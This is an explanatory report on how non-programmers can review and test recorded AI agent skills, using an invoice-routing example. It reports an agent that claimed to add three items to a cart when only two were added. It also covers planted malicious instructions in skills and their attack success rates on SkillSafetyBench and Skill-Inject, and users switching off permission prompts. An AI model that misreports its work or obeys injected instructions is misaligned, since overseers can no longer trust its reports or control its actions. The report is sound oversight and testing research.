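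*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) collected advice on writing SKILL.md files from 29 sources and found that over 99% of real files broke at least one recommendation. These problems rarely disappeared in later versions. Breaking a recommendation doesn't make a skill wrong, though, and the bookkeeper can't use a warning that applies to nearly every skill to pick out a bad one.

A clear description can also differ from what the agent does. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web agent to order food. One agent reported putting three items in the cart. The participant believed the report, but the cart held only two.

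### What happened when people looked for errors

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the study closest to the bookkeeper's situation. Virk and Liu gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a TV company's sales data. A model had written and run the code, and participants saw only a plain-language explanation. The researchers had corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, so the task was easier than checking a skill whose text might be misleading.

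Virk and Liu also tried to make participants skeptical. On every task they warned that the AI often made mistakes, and they asked participants to restate its method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Even so, participants didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain this. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales didn't account for holidays, and most of the marketers didn't object. Another analysis was supposed to consider prices from $800 to $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed.

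Participants were better at spotting a wrong statement than a missing one, which is a concern because recorded skills often have gaps. The bookkeeper may notice the word "Northgate" in the wrong place but not notice that a rule about duplicates is missing. But these participants were judging unfamiliar analyses of someone else's data. The bookkeeper knows which invoices should go to the manager, and may do better at checking that part of the skill.

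#### Checks that can't reveal the error

Being able to read code helps, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will fix an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the built-in checks didn't detect. Beginners fixed 17% of these errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

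Participants missed an error in 71 attempts. In 79% of these, they rated their confidence in their work at least 4 out of 5. In 65 of the 71, they did more than run the required check, but often the extra check could not have exposed the error.

One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed 28 errors, 26 of them after a check aimed at a particular requirement.

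People who don't read code can also think of revealing test cases. The bookkeeper could ask what the invoice skill would do with a $1,150 invoice from Corley, rather than whether the skill looks right. Deciding on the correct answer first helps keep a fluent explanation from changing it.

Participants improved after they saw their results, fixing 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. But their alertness may fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, a few weeks without a visible failure could make the bookkeeper less careful.

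### What spreadsheets show

Office workers have written their own programs as spreadsheets for decades, and many contain errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. If errors are independent, a result that depends on 25 such cells has about a 63% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.961²⁵). Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them.

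The 3.9% figure doesn't apply to recorded skills, because a model writes their text. Panko's figures on finding errors are more relevant. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found an average of 60% of its errors. Omissions were especially hard to find, as they were for Virk and Liu's marketers. In one study, people with spreadsheet experience inspected faster but didn't find more errors.

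Panko also explains that people remain confident because they remember the errors they caught and cannot count the ones they missed. Panko concludes that spreadsheets need far more testing, not just more careful authors.

A skill is harder to inspect than a spreadsheet in one respect, because even a bookkeeper who understands every sentence in the skill can't be sure how the agent will apply it on a given run.

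### Approving actions one at a time

Judging each action as it comes up is a poor substitute for judging the whole skill when there are many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe actions, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment in the same report is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

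An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers may have cared less about the outcome because they weren't working on their own projects. The requests also contained computer commands, and a bookkeeper would probably understand a plain request such as "send this invoice to the manager" much better, but could still approve it out of habit.

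Anthropic planned to make the automatic check the default starting in late October for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Like the guards described earlier, it looks for risky actions and would probably miss an invoice sent under the wrong rule.

People are more critical of plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake. Still, the difference suggests that one review of the whole procedure gets more attention than dozens of small approvals.

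#### How habits change with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

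Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent. People who schedule a skill give up this oversight, which experienced users seem to prefer, because nobody is there to interrupt a scheduled run.

### Ways to review a skill without reading code

There are several ways to present a skill's behavior in plain language. The examples below show how each might reveal that the invoice skill follows the Northgate rule:

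| Form of review | Example | Tested with users? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list of steps | "Step 4: Email Northgate invoices to the manager" | Yes, with mixed results |
| Requirements and assumptions | "Assumes that the supplier determines which invoices go to the manager" | Yes, for answers an agent had already given |
| Questions about ambiguous rules | "Should a $1,150 invoice from Corley go to the manager?" | Yes, with computer science students |
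| Preview of effects | "Will email one invoice to the manager" | Apparently not |
| Worked run on past data | Last week's 12 invoices, with the agent's decision next to each | Apparently not |

#### Lists of steps

Virk and Liu tested numbered steps in a second survey, with 18 new participants. Eight of the nine people who saw numbered steps noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with five of the ten who read ordinary paragraphs in the first survey. The numbered steps made no substantial difference to how often people noticed the other flaws.

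The researchers also listed two alternatives for each step. People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but on three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. With nine people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

A list of steps can also reassure people too much. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web agent's answers. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the steps seemed reasonable. The researchers tested the designs on different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

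Editing the steps may not solve this problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as planning a trip, then oversaw the agent as it carried out the plan. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, taking part in the planning didn't help people trust the agent to the right degree. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's editable list.

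#### Assumptions

A list of assumptions is promising because it shows choices that the maker didn't know the model had made. In a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the agent's full record and tested the design on 12 other employees. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this design and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much.

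People who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The new design put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false. A skill review should therefore not mark a rule as correct when the only evidence is the model's own report.

#### Questions about cases

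Asking people questions has had the best results so far, though with small programs rather than skills. The students in the earlier study by Barnaby and colleagues answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not ask at the right moments. A model with high confidence in the Northgate rule is unlikely to ask about it, so the bookkeeper should also ask the model about a few cases without waiting for its questions.

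#### Previews and worked runs

There appears to be no published test of whether a preview of effects helps people catch errors in a skill. A preview could still mislead if it listed only what the agent would do. "Will email one invoice" sounds harmless, and it hides the three large invoices that the manager should also have received. Because people tend to overlook omissions, the preview should include them:

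```
If this skill had run on last week's 12 invoices, it would have:
- added 12 rows to invoices.xlsx
- emailed 1 invoice to the manager: Northgate, $180
- left 11 invoices unsent, the largest from Corley for $1,150
```

The bookkeeper could see from the last two lines that something is wrong. But if a model wrote this preview only from reading the skill, the preview is a prediction, and the agent might act differently. A worked run is better evidence because the agent processes the invoices, with emailing turned off. Like any test of the rule, the run should use a different week from the recorded one.

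Some of Virk and Liu's participants similarly wanted to see concrete results, such as a chart of the forecasts, and found abstract statistics unconvincing. Their preference doesn't prove that they would have caught more errors, but the bookkeeper does know how to judge a list of real invoices.

### Review by other people in an organization

A second reader can catch errors that the maker missed. If two people each find 60% of errors and their results are independent, together they find 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The real gain is probably smaller, because both are likely to overlook the same omissions.

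Working together can also prevent errors. In an experiment described in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), students working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, pairs in 3.8% and groups of four in 1.9%. But 64% of the spreadsheets made by groups of four contained an error.

People rarely ask someone else to review AI-written code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of how they checked such code. Just over half described running it, and only 2% mentioned review by another person. An office that wants a second person to review its skills will probably have to require it.

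The reviewer also needs the right knowledge. An IT administrator can check which accounts the invoice skill uses and what its scripts do, but may not know that the threshold is $500. The manager knows the threshold but may not be able to read a script. For a skill that sends invoices or pays suppliers, it makes sense to have the administrator check access and the manager check the rule.

#### What administrators can control

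The strictest control is to turn recording off. In Codex, an administrator can do this with one setting, but according to OpenAI, the same setting also turns off Computer Use. A firm that used it to stop employees from recording their screens would also lose the agent's ability to click through apps it has no other way to connect to.

Other controls limit what a skill can do. At Snowflake, each skill runs with its user's permissions and can use only the tools and data that the agent already has. Administrators also decide whether the agent may run code. Without that permission, people can't create skills by chatting or run skills that depend on scripts, but they can still upload a skill that contains only instructions. This limit helps makers who can't check code, although the written instructions can still be wrong.

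A firm can also approve skills before employees share them. Anthropic lets organizations on its Team and Enterprise plans make a skill available to all their users. That is a good time to review the skill, because once it is shared, one wrong rule could affect everyone's work.

An inventory would help after approval. It could list each skill's owner, the accounts and files it uses, the people it can contact, its schedule and the date of its last review. If the manager left the firm, someone could search the inventory for every skill that emails them. The inventory would have to include private skills that run on a schedule, because even an unshared skill can send the wrong invoice every week.

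#### The cost of control

Corrections also have to wait for approval. If the manager raises the threshold to $750 and the review takes two weeks, the bookkeeper must either turn the skill off or let it keep using the old figure in the meantime. A quicker review for small changes would help, but someone would still need to compare the versions, because changing one number can affect what the skill does more than rewriting a page of its instructions.

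People also find ways around controls that slow them down. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. These users are mostly programmers, but office workers have easy workarounds too. A bookkeeper waiting for approval could record the job with a personal account or paste the same instructions into an ordinary chat. Neither would appear in the firm's inventory, and using a personal account would also put supplier invoices outside the firm's control.

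It therefore seems better to match the amount of review to the harm a skill could do. The bookkeeper could use a private skill without review if it only drafts emails. A reviewer would have to approve the skill before it sends messages by itself, makes payments, runs on a schedule or goes to colleagues. No study appears to have tested this arrangement for skills, but it would reserve reviewers' time for the cases where a mistake is hardest to undo.

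## Which tests would catch a faulty skill before it is used?

No single test catches every faulty skill, because faults show up in different places. A password in SKILL.md is visible in the text, a wrong rule shows in the results of a run, and an occasional misread amount may show in only one run out of fifty. For the invoice skill, the main tests and the faults they could catch are:

| Test | Example of a fault it could catch |
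|---|---|
| Static check | The text contains a supplier's bank details |
| Trial run on new invoices, with a check of the final state | Only Northgate invoices go to the manager |
| Check of every action | The agent signs in as the manager |
| Repeated runs | The $500 limit applies before tax in some weeks and after tax in others |
| Loading test | The skill opens when someone asks about an invoice the firm is sending out |

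A person can run a rough version of each test without writing code. Knowing the right answers is harder, but a test can't identify a faulty skill without them.

### Reading the files

A static check inspects a skill's text and code without running it. The simplest kind checks only the format. For example, the free tool skills-ref, which Anthropic recommends running before uploading a skill, reports problems such as a name that doesn't match the folder. It needs a command line, but a user can instead ask Claude to compare the folder with the standard. An invoice skill with the Northgate rule would pass both of these checks.

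Some static checks also score a skill's content, but a high score is weak evidence that the skill works. *SkillGenBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored skills from five automatic skill-writing methods on features such as clear steps and preserved constraints, then tested the skills with an agent. Agents did best with skills from the method with the lowest average score, 44.6 out of 100. With skills from the highest-scoring method, at 59.1, they did slightly worse than with no skill. These differences in success were small enough to be chance, but they provide no evidence that higher-scoring skills work better.

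Static checks are most useful for finding things that should not be in a skill at all, such as a password, an unfamiliar email address or a script that downloads other code.

### Trying the skill on new invoices

In a trial run, the agent carries out the skill in an isolated environment where its actions cannot do lasting harm. The bookkeeper could use a copy of the spreadsheet, a folder of old invoices in place of the portal, and an email tool that only saves drafts.

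After the run, the bookkeeper should check what changed instead of relying on the agent's report. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a strict version of this check to 507 business tasks. An agent succeeds only if it makes all the required changes and no others. An agent that produced twelve correct rows but also sent one unwanted email would fail.

A run tests only the instructions that happen to apply. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) rewrote the instructions in 202 SkillsBench skills in the form "When this happens, the agent shall do that", then checked how often the "when" part came up. Across five combinations of model and harness, the benchmark's tasks exercised an average of only 39% to 46% of the instructions. Even successful runs exercised only 50% to 61%. A model made most of these judgments, and it agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample, so the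 figures are approximate.

A trial with twelve clean invoices would not test the sample skill's instruction about unreadable amounts. The bookkeeper could go through SKILL.md and, for each instruction, find an old invoice it applies to.

Tan and colleagues also looked at instructions that applied but that the agent didn't follow. They made those instructions more prominent, without adding new information, and reran the failed tasks. An average of 16% then passed. Some would probably have passed on a second attempt anyway, but the result suggests that moving or emphasizing an existing sentence is sometimes the right fix.

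### Checking the actions as well as the result

Checking only a skill's result can miss a faulty step. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that searches documents. Someone improves how it ranks the results but accidentally drops a step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same on searches with no duplicates, so checking the steps reveals the omission but checking the result does not.

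Their system therefore uses three kinds of check. For the invoice skill, an outcome check might require two drafts to the manager. A trace check might require the agent to look for an invoice in the spreadsheet before adding a row. A negative check might fail the run if the agent uses the manager's login, even if the job finishes correctly.

The bookkeeper can do some of this by reading the record of a trial run, if the app shows each step. Checking only the steps that matter makes sense, because the agent may not use the same tools as the person who recorded the job.

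### A test set for the invoice skill

The first test should be the week described earlier, with large invoices from Corley, Birch and Aldine and a small one from Northgate, because it separates the $500 rule from the two wrong rules. The next six cases look for faults that an ordinary week might not show:

| Case | Correct handling | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice for exactly $500 | Add a row, send no email | The skill treats "over 500" as "500 or more" |
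| An invoice for €480 | The office must decide: convert it or mark it for a person | The agent compares the number and ignores the currency |
| An invoice the supplier sent twice, under two file names | One row and at most one email | The agent recognizes duplicates by file name, not invoice number |
| A credit note for $700 | Enter it as a negative amount; the office must decide whether the manager sees it | The agent treats money owed to the firm as a bill |
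| A week with no invoices | No rows, no emails, and a report of zero | The agent enters old invoices again or ends without a report |
| A portal page with a new layout | Find every invoice, or stop and report the problem | The skill depends on positions on the page, or reads only the first page |

At an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro, the €480 invoice is worth $528, so an agent that ignores the currency would fail to send it to the manager. If the agent enters the credit note as a bill, the week's total will be $1,400 too high.

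Writing the table tests the skill before anything is run, because the bookkeeper would find that the sample SKILL.md has no instructions for other currencies, credit notes or a changed page. The $500 case is also worth raising with the manager, who may have meant "500 or more."

The bookkeeper can't redesign the supplier's portal, but can change the sort order, show fewer invoices per page or give the agent a saved copy of the page with the columns rearranged. Mixing the odd invoices with ordinary ones makes a better test, because an agent may examine an odd invoice more carefully on its own than as the ninth of twelve.

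The bookkeeper may also fix the skill only for these examples. If the agent fails on the €480 invoice, the bookkeeper might add a line about euros, and the same test would then pass. The bookkeeper could use an invoice in Canadian dollars to check whether the skill now handles currencies in general.

### How many runs are enough?

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of a test. This is stricter than the older pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs.

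If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs don't affect one another, pass^k equals *pᵏ* and pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.2% chance of at least one success in three runs (pass@3), but only a 51.2% chance of three successes (pass^3). *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar gap, with coding agents scoring two to three times lower when all three attempts had to pass. Pass@k suits someone who can try several times and keep the best result, but the bookkeeper needs pass^k because the skill has to handle every week's emails correctly.

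According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only the average success rate for one attempt, and too often they base that rate on a single run.

Pass^k also takes many runs to estimate. The usual method considers every possible set of *k* runs from the test and calculates the share with no failures. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives 16.8%. With nine successes, the usual method would give 20%, and with ten it would give 100%. Because one run can change the estimate that much, ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably.

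#### When all the tests pass

Passing every test is also weaker evidence than people tend to expect. Suppose the skill passes ten independent tests that resemble ordinary weeks. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of ten passes is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. That chance is below 5% only when *f* is above about 26%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the ten passes rule out only failure rates higher than that.

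| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer, except when there are very few tests. To show that the skill gets at least 98% of weeks right, the bookkeeper would need to test it on 149 weeks of invoices, almost three years' worth, without finding an error.

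These figures hold only if the tests are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) both warn that repeated runs often aren't, because they can share a prompt, saved data or an unusually easy task. Repeating a test can reveal inconsistent behavior, but finding a rule that is consistently wrong requires a different test. For example, a skill with the Northgate rule would probably pass on the recorded week a hundred times in a row and fail on the Corley invoice every time.

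The six special cases can't provide a failure rate either, since the bookkeeper chose them for being difficult. A sensible plan is to run the skill several times on each of them to find faults, then on ten or twenty ordinary past weeks to see how often it fails. If a run fails and the bookkeeper changes the skill, the count has to start again, because the earlier passes were for a different version.

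### TRUSS: a static check, a trial run and repair

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027) combined several of these tests in *TRUSS*, an automatic system that writes a skill, tests it and repairs it in four steps. They described it in August 2026, ahead of a conference in July 2027.

1. **Generator.** A model reads source material, such as documents or code, and writes a complete skill, including any scripts. In the main experiment it also sees a description of the task. TRUSS then freezes the files, so that every later finding refers to one exact version.
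2. **Static check.** TRUSS compares what the skill promises with the source material and other evidence, then examines the whole folder against nine safety properties. If the text can't settle a question, TRUSS turns it into something to watch for during the trial run. A skill that contradicts the evidence goes back for repair.
3. **Supervised trial run.** An agent uses the skill in a temporary workspace with made-up data. Its commands have no network connection, and its web requests go to imitation services. A separate component reviews each action before it takes effect. If it blocks an unsafe action, the attempt still counts against the skill. At the end, TRUSS checks the final state and whether the agent's report agrees with it.
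4. **Repair.** A model receives each failure, the passage responsible and a list of what already works, so that it can avoid breaking those parts. The revised skill starts again from the static check. If the system runs out of attempts, it returns the skill without certifying it, along with the unresolved problems.

The nine properties are fairly abstract. The examples here show what they could mean for the invoice skill:

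| Property | Example for the invoice skill | When TRUSS checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Control integrity | Hidden instructions can't redirect the agent | Static check |
| Access boundary | The agent opens only the portal, spreadsheet and mailbox | Static check |
| Execution integrity | Any script comes from a trusted source | Static check |
| Lifecycle isolation | Nothing keeps running after the job ends | Both |
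| Resource boundedness | The agent doesn't send hundreds of emails | Both |
| Evidence integrity | The reported number of rows matches the spreadsheet | Trial run |
| Authority integrity | The agent doesn't approve invoices as the manager | Trial run |
| Composition integrity | The agent doesn't trust another tool's output as an instruction | Both |
| Transaction safety | The agent makes no payment outside the firm's policy | Both |

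#### The objective

Zhang and colleagues express the goal as a score for each possible skill:

*F* − (*λ*/*J*) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R_J*)

*F* is the average gain in task success in a paired comparison. *J* is the number of safety properties, nine here. Each *R* is the share of runs that break one property, and *λ* is the weight given to safety. The best skill has the highest average gain minus weighted average risk.

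Suppose one skill raises the success rate from 40% to 70% but breaks one of the nine properties in 45% of runs. Its gain is 0.30 and its average risk is 0.45/9, or 0.05. Its score is the gain minus *λ* times the average risk, which is 0.25 if *λ* is 1 and 0.10 if *λ* is 4. A safer skill that raises the success rate to only 55% and breaks none of the properties scores 0.15 in both cases, so the riskier skill ranks higher when *λ* is 1 and lower when *λ* is 4.

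Averaging over nine properties makes a single serious fault look small. TRUSS is stricter in practice than its formula, because it certifies a skill only after resolving every property that applies in the situations it tried.

#### Results on 187 tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested TRUSS on all 187 tasks in SkillGenBench:

| | No skill | Model's skill without TRUSS checks | Skill from TRUSS |
|---|---|---|---|
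| Task success | 17.11% (32 tasks) | 29.95% (56) | 52.94% (99) |
| Security rate | 50.80% (95 tasks) | 75.40% (141) | 100% (187) |

The gain in success, as measured by hidden tests, is large, but the benchmark was designed so that the starting success rate would be low. Zhou and colleagues, who built the benchmark, sent a task back for changes if a strong model could solve it at least 20% of the time without the source material, or 50% of the time with it. The gain on everyday office work would probably be smaller.

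The generator was also told which task the skill was for. SkillGenBench has a second setting that hides later tasks while the model writes the skill. This is closer to the bookkeeper's situation, since next month's invoices don't exist yet, but the main results don't include a figure for this setting. They also don't separate the effects of the static check, the trial run and the repair, so it is unclear which of these a simpler product should copy.

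The security rate is based on three controlled tests, which do not cover all nine properties. Agents with a rate of 100% failed none of those tests but could still be unsafe in other ways.

#### Half the attacks still worked

A harder safety test used the 155 SkillSafetyBench cases from Jin and colleagues, in which hostile material sits in or around a skill. With GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded in 60 cases (38.71%) before repair and 30 (19.35%) afterwards. With GPT-5.4, successful attacks fell from 72 to 46. The repairs didn't make any previously safe case unsafe.

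Half the original attacks on GPT-5.5 still worked after repair. One likely reason is that some of the hostile material was in nearby files, such as notes and saved memories, so editing the skill might not remove it. GPT-5.5 completed 98 of the tasks after repair, but the attack also succeeded in 16 of those, which a check of task completion alone would have missed.

#### What the perfect detection score rests on

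TRUSS also detected every vulnerable skill, with no false alarms, in a test on 84 pairs of skills from the Skill-Inject benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues. Each pair had a clean version and one with a planted malicious instruction. A model that only judged the files found 19% of the planted instructions. The static check found 94%, but about 18% of its warnings were wrong. The trial run resolved the remaining errors.

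This is good evidence that trial runs add something, but weaker evidence that TRUSS would never miss a bad skill. By the same calculation as before, no misses in 84 independent tests still allow a miss rate of up to about 3.5%, and the same limit applies to false alarms. The benchmark has only 23 skills, so many of the pairs share a skill and aren't fully independent.

Half the skills in the test were malicious, but the marketplace study described earlier confirmed only 21 malicious skills among 25,187. The test can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, which would produce about 250 false alarms in that marketplace, compared with 21 confirmed malicious skills.

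The test also included only planted attacks. The Northgate rule breaks none of the nine properties. TRUSS might catch it when checking the results, but only if the task description included the $500 rule.

### Anthropic's skill-creator

Few bookkeepers could set up a system like TRUSS, but Claude users can get some of the same tests from skill-creator, a skill that helps people write other skills. In January 2026, Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* noted that skill-creator didn't run automated tests. Anthropic added them in a later update because, according to *Improving skill-creator*, most people who write skills are experts in their subject, not engineers, and can't easily tell whether a skill still works.

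Under the public instructions in Anthropic's *Skill Creator*, Claude drafts a skill, then suggests two or three realistic requests to test it and asks the user whether they look right. Separate agents then carry out each request with and without the skill, or with the new and old versions if the user is improving an existing skill. Meanwhile, Claude writes checks, such as "the spreadsheet has 12 new rows", and explains them to the user.

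The results page shows each output next to a comment box. A second tab shows the pass rates, times and costs. Claude revises the skill to address the comments, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied or the skill stops improving.

The user doesn't write any code, but has to judge whether the requests are typical and whether the checks and outputs are correct. Claude treats an empty comment box as approval, so a bookkeeper who looks closely at two results and skips the third has approved all three. Writing "correct" or "wrong" in every box is safer.

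Two or three requests are also very few, since a skill that passes three independent tests could still fail more than half the time (see the table above). The bookkeeper can ask Claude to add the six cases from the test set. Test requests can have real effects if the agent is connected to real accounts, so they need the same precautions as any other trial run.

Where the tests run affects what they can catch. In an ordinary Claude chat, the model that wrote the skill also carries out the test requests, and no requests are run without the skill for comparison. Anthropic's instructions describe this as less rigorous. If the skill mentions only "large invoices", the model may still apply the $500 limit because the recording is in its context. A new agent using the skill next Monday won't have that information. Cowork runs the tests with separate agents and also includes Record a skill, so the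 bookkeeper can record and test the skill in the same app.

No published study appears to have measured how many faulty skills these tests catch when a user takes part. Zhou and colleagues included skill-creator in their benchmark without a user to review the results. With its skills, agents solved 12.2% of the code-based tasks and 22.9% of the document-based tasks, compared with 13.8% and 23.4% without any skills. The tasks were difficult and the differences are too small to mean much, but skill-creator gave no clear benefit by itself.

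### Does the skill load when it should?

All the tests so far assume that the agent opens the skill. A loading test uses a list of requests, some of which should open it and some of which should not. Skill-creator writes 20 of them for the user to review. The most useful are near misses that share words with the skill's description:

| Request | Should the invoice skill open? |
|---|---|
| "can you log the bills that came in from suppliers this week" | Yes |
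| "Enter the new invoices and tell Dana about the big ones" | Yes |
| "Make an invoice for the work we did for Corley" | No |
| "How much did we pay Northgate last year?" | No |

Claude tries each request three times because its decision whether to load the skill can vary. It uses 60% of the requests to improve the skill's description and keeps the other 40% to choose the best version, so that the description doesn't just fit the examples it was written for. Anthropic reports that this improved loading for five of its six document skills but doesn't say by how much. Its January guide suggests a rough target: a skill should load for 90% of relevant requests.

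The automatic version of this test needs Claude Code, but the bookkeeper can type ten requests by hand and see which ones open the skill. In daily use, it can be hard to notice that the skill didn't open. According to Anthropic, Claude may not open a skill for a simple task that it can do alone, even if the description fits perfectly. If the bookkeeper asks it to "add this one invoice to the spreadsheet", it might add the row correctly without reading the $500 rule. Naming the skill in the request helps with this too, as does naming it in the instructions for a scheduled task.

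### Who supplies the correct answers?

A model can write the test as well as the skill, but it may make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly inferred from the recording that only Northgate invoices go to the manager, it might also write a test that the skill passes by not sending the manager the $1,150 Corley invoice.

Models have trouble writing good tests even when they have a full description of what a program should do, as *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found with coding agents. To score a set of tests, the benchmark breaks the program in many ways and counts how many of the broken versions the tests catch.

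The bookkeeper can apply the same idea by changing "over USD 500" to "over USD 5,000" in a copy of the skill and running the tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't check the threshold. Changing "over" to "at least" shows whether they check the invoice of exactly USD 500.

According to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), the right answers for testing generated code may come from checks that someone supplies, tests that a model writes or results that a person confirms. Confirming results is the easiest option for someone who doesn't write code, as long as they write down the right answers before the run. Some systems create a skill from successful runs and then test it on the same tasks, which can't show whether it works on others.

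For ordinary weeks, the sent mail and the old spreadsheet already contain most of the answers. These records don't depend on how the model understood the recording. But they include past mistakes and exceptions, so when the skill and a record disagree, either could be wrong. If the skill flags a $640 invoice from last March that never went to the manager, the bookkeeper may have forgotten to send it.

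Past records don't show how to handle cases that have never come up. Only the manager can decide whether an invoice for exactly $500 counts as large, or whether credit notes should also go to the manager. These questions would take a few minutes to answer, and the answers belong in both the skill and the tests.

### Keeping the tests for later versions

A skill that passes today may fail after an edit or a change of model, so the tests are worth keeping and rerunning. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed benchmarks for skills up to May 2026 and found none that followed a skill through several rounds of changes. Safety benchmarks also checked a skill only once, before installation.

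Ding and colleagues found other gaps too. Most benchmarks report only whether a task passed or failed and leave out cost, speed and the type of error. Many don't report how reliable their automatic checkers are. Benchmarks for generating skills cover far fewer tasks than those for using them. People record skills in desktop apps and web pages, but Ding and colleagues point out that most skill systems rely on text and are poorly suited to these settings, where what the agent sees on the screen matters.

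In November, Yi and colleagues addressed the first of these gaps by following agents through up to 1,000 rounds in which their skills could change. Their system usually keeps eight tests for each skill, based on earlier successful and failed runs. When a model proposes a new version of a skill, the system accepts it, sends it back for repair or rejects it. Across 12 comparisons, agents with this system scored 8.3 to 11.4 points higher on old tasks. They scored 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on new ones, probably because the tests sometimes blocked or delayed useful changes.

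The tests have to stay the same while the skill changes. Harmful changes got through 9% of the time with fixed tests and 24% of the time with tests written for the new version. If an assistant rewrites the invoice skill and drops the $500 rule, tests based on the new text won't check for it.

Yi and colleagues also give an upper limit on how many of a skill's past uses can be broken by a change that passes the tests. If the tests cover 80% of those uses and always judge them correctly, the change can break at most the other 20%. They estimate that their own tests covered between 71% and 89%.

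A test that requires exactly the same output as before is usually too strict. On reworded tasks, skills passed 71.0% of tests that required identical output and 90.3% of tests that allowed equivalent answers. For the invoice skill, the amount and recipient should match, but the wording of the email can vary.

Skill-creator saves its test requests in a file, so the bookkeeper can run them again whenever the skill or the model changes. The table of invoices and correct answers is better kept elsewhere, such as in a separate spreadsheet, so that an assistant asked to improve the skill doesn't also change the answers.
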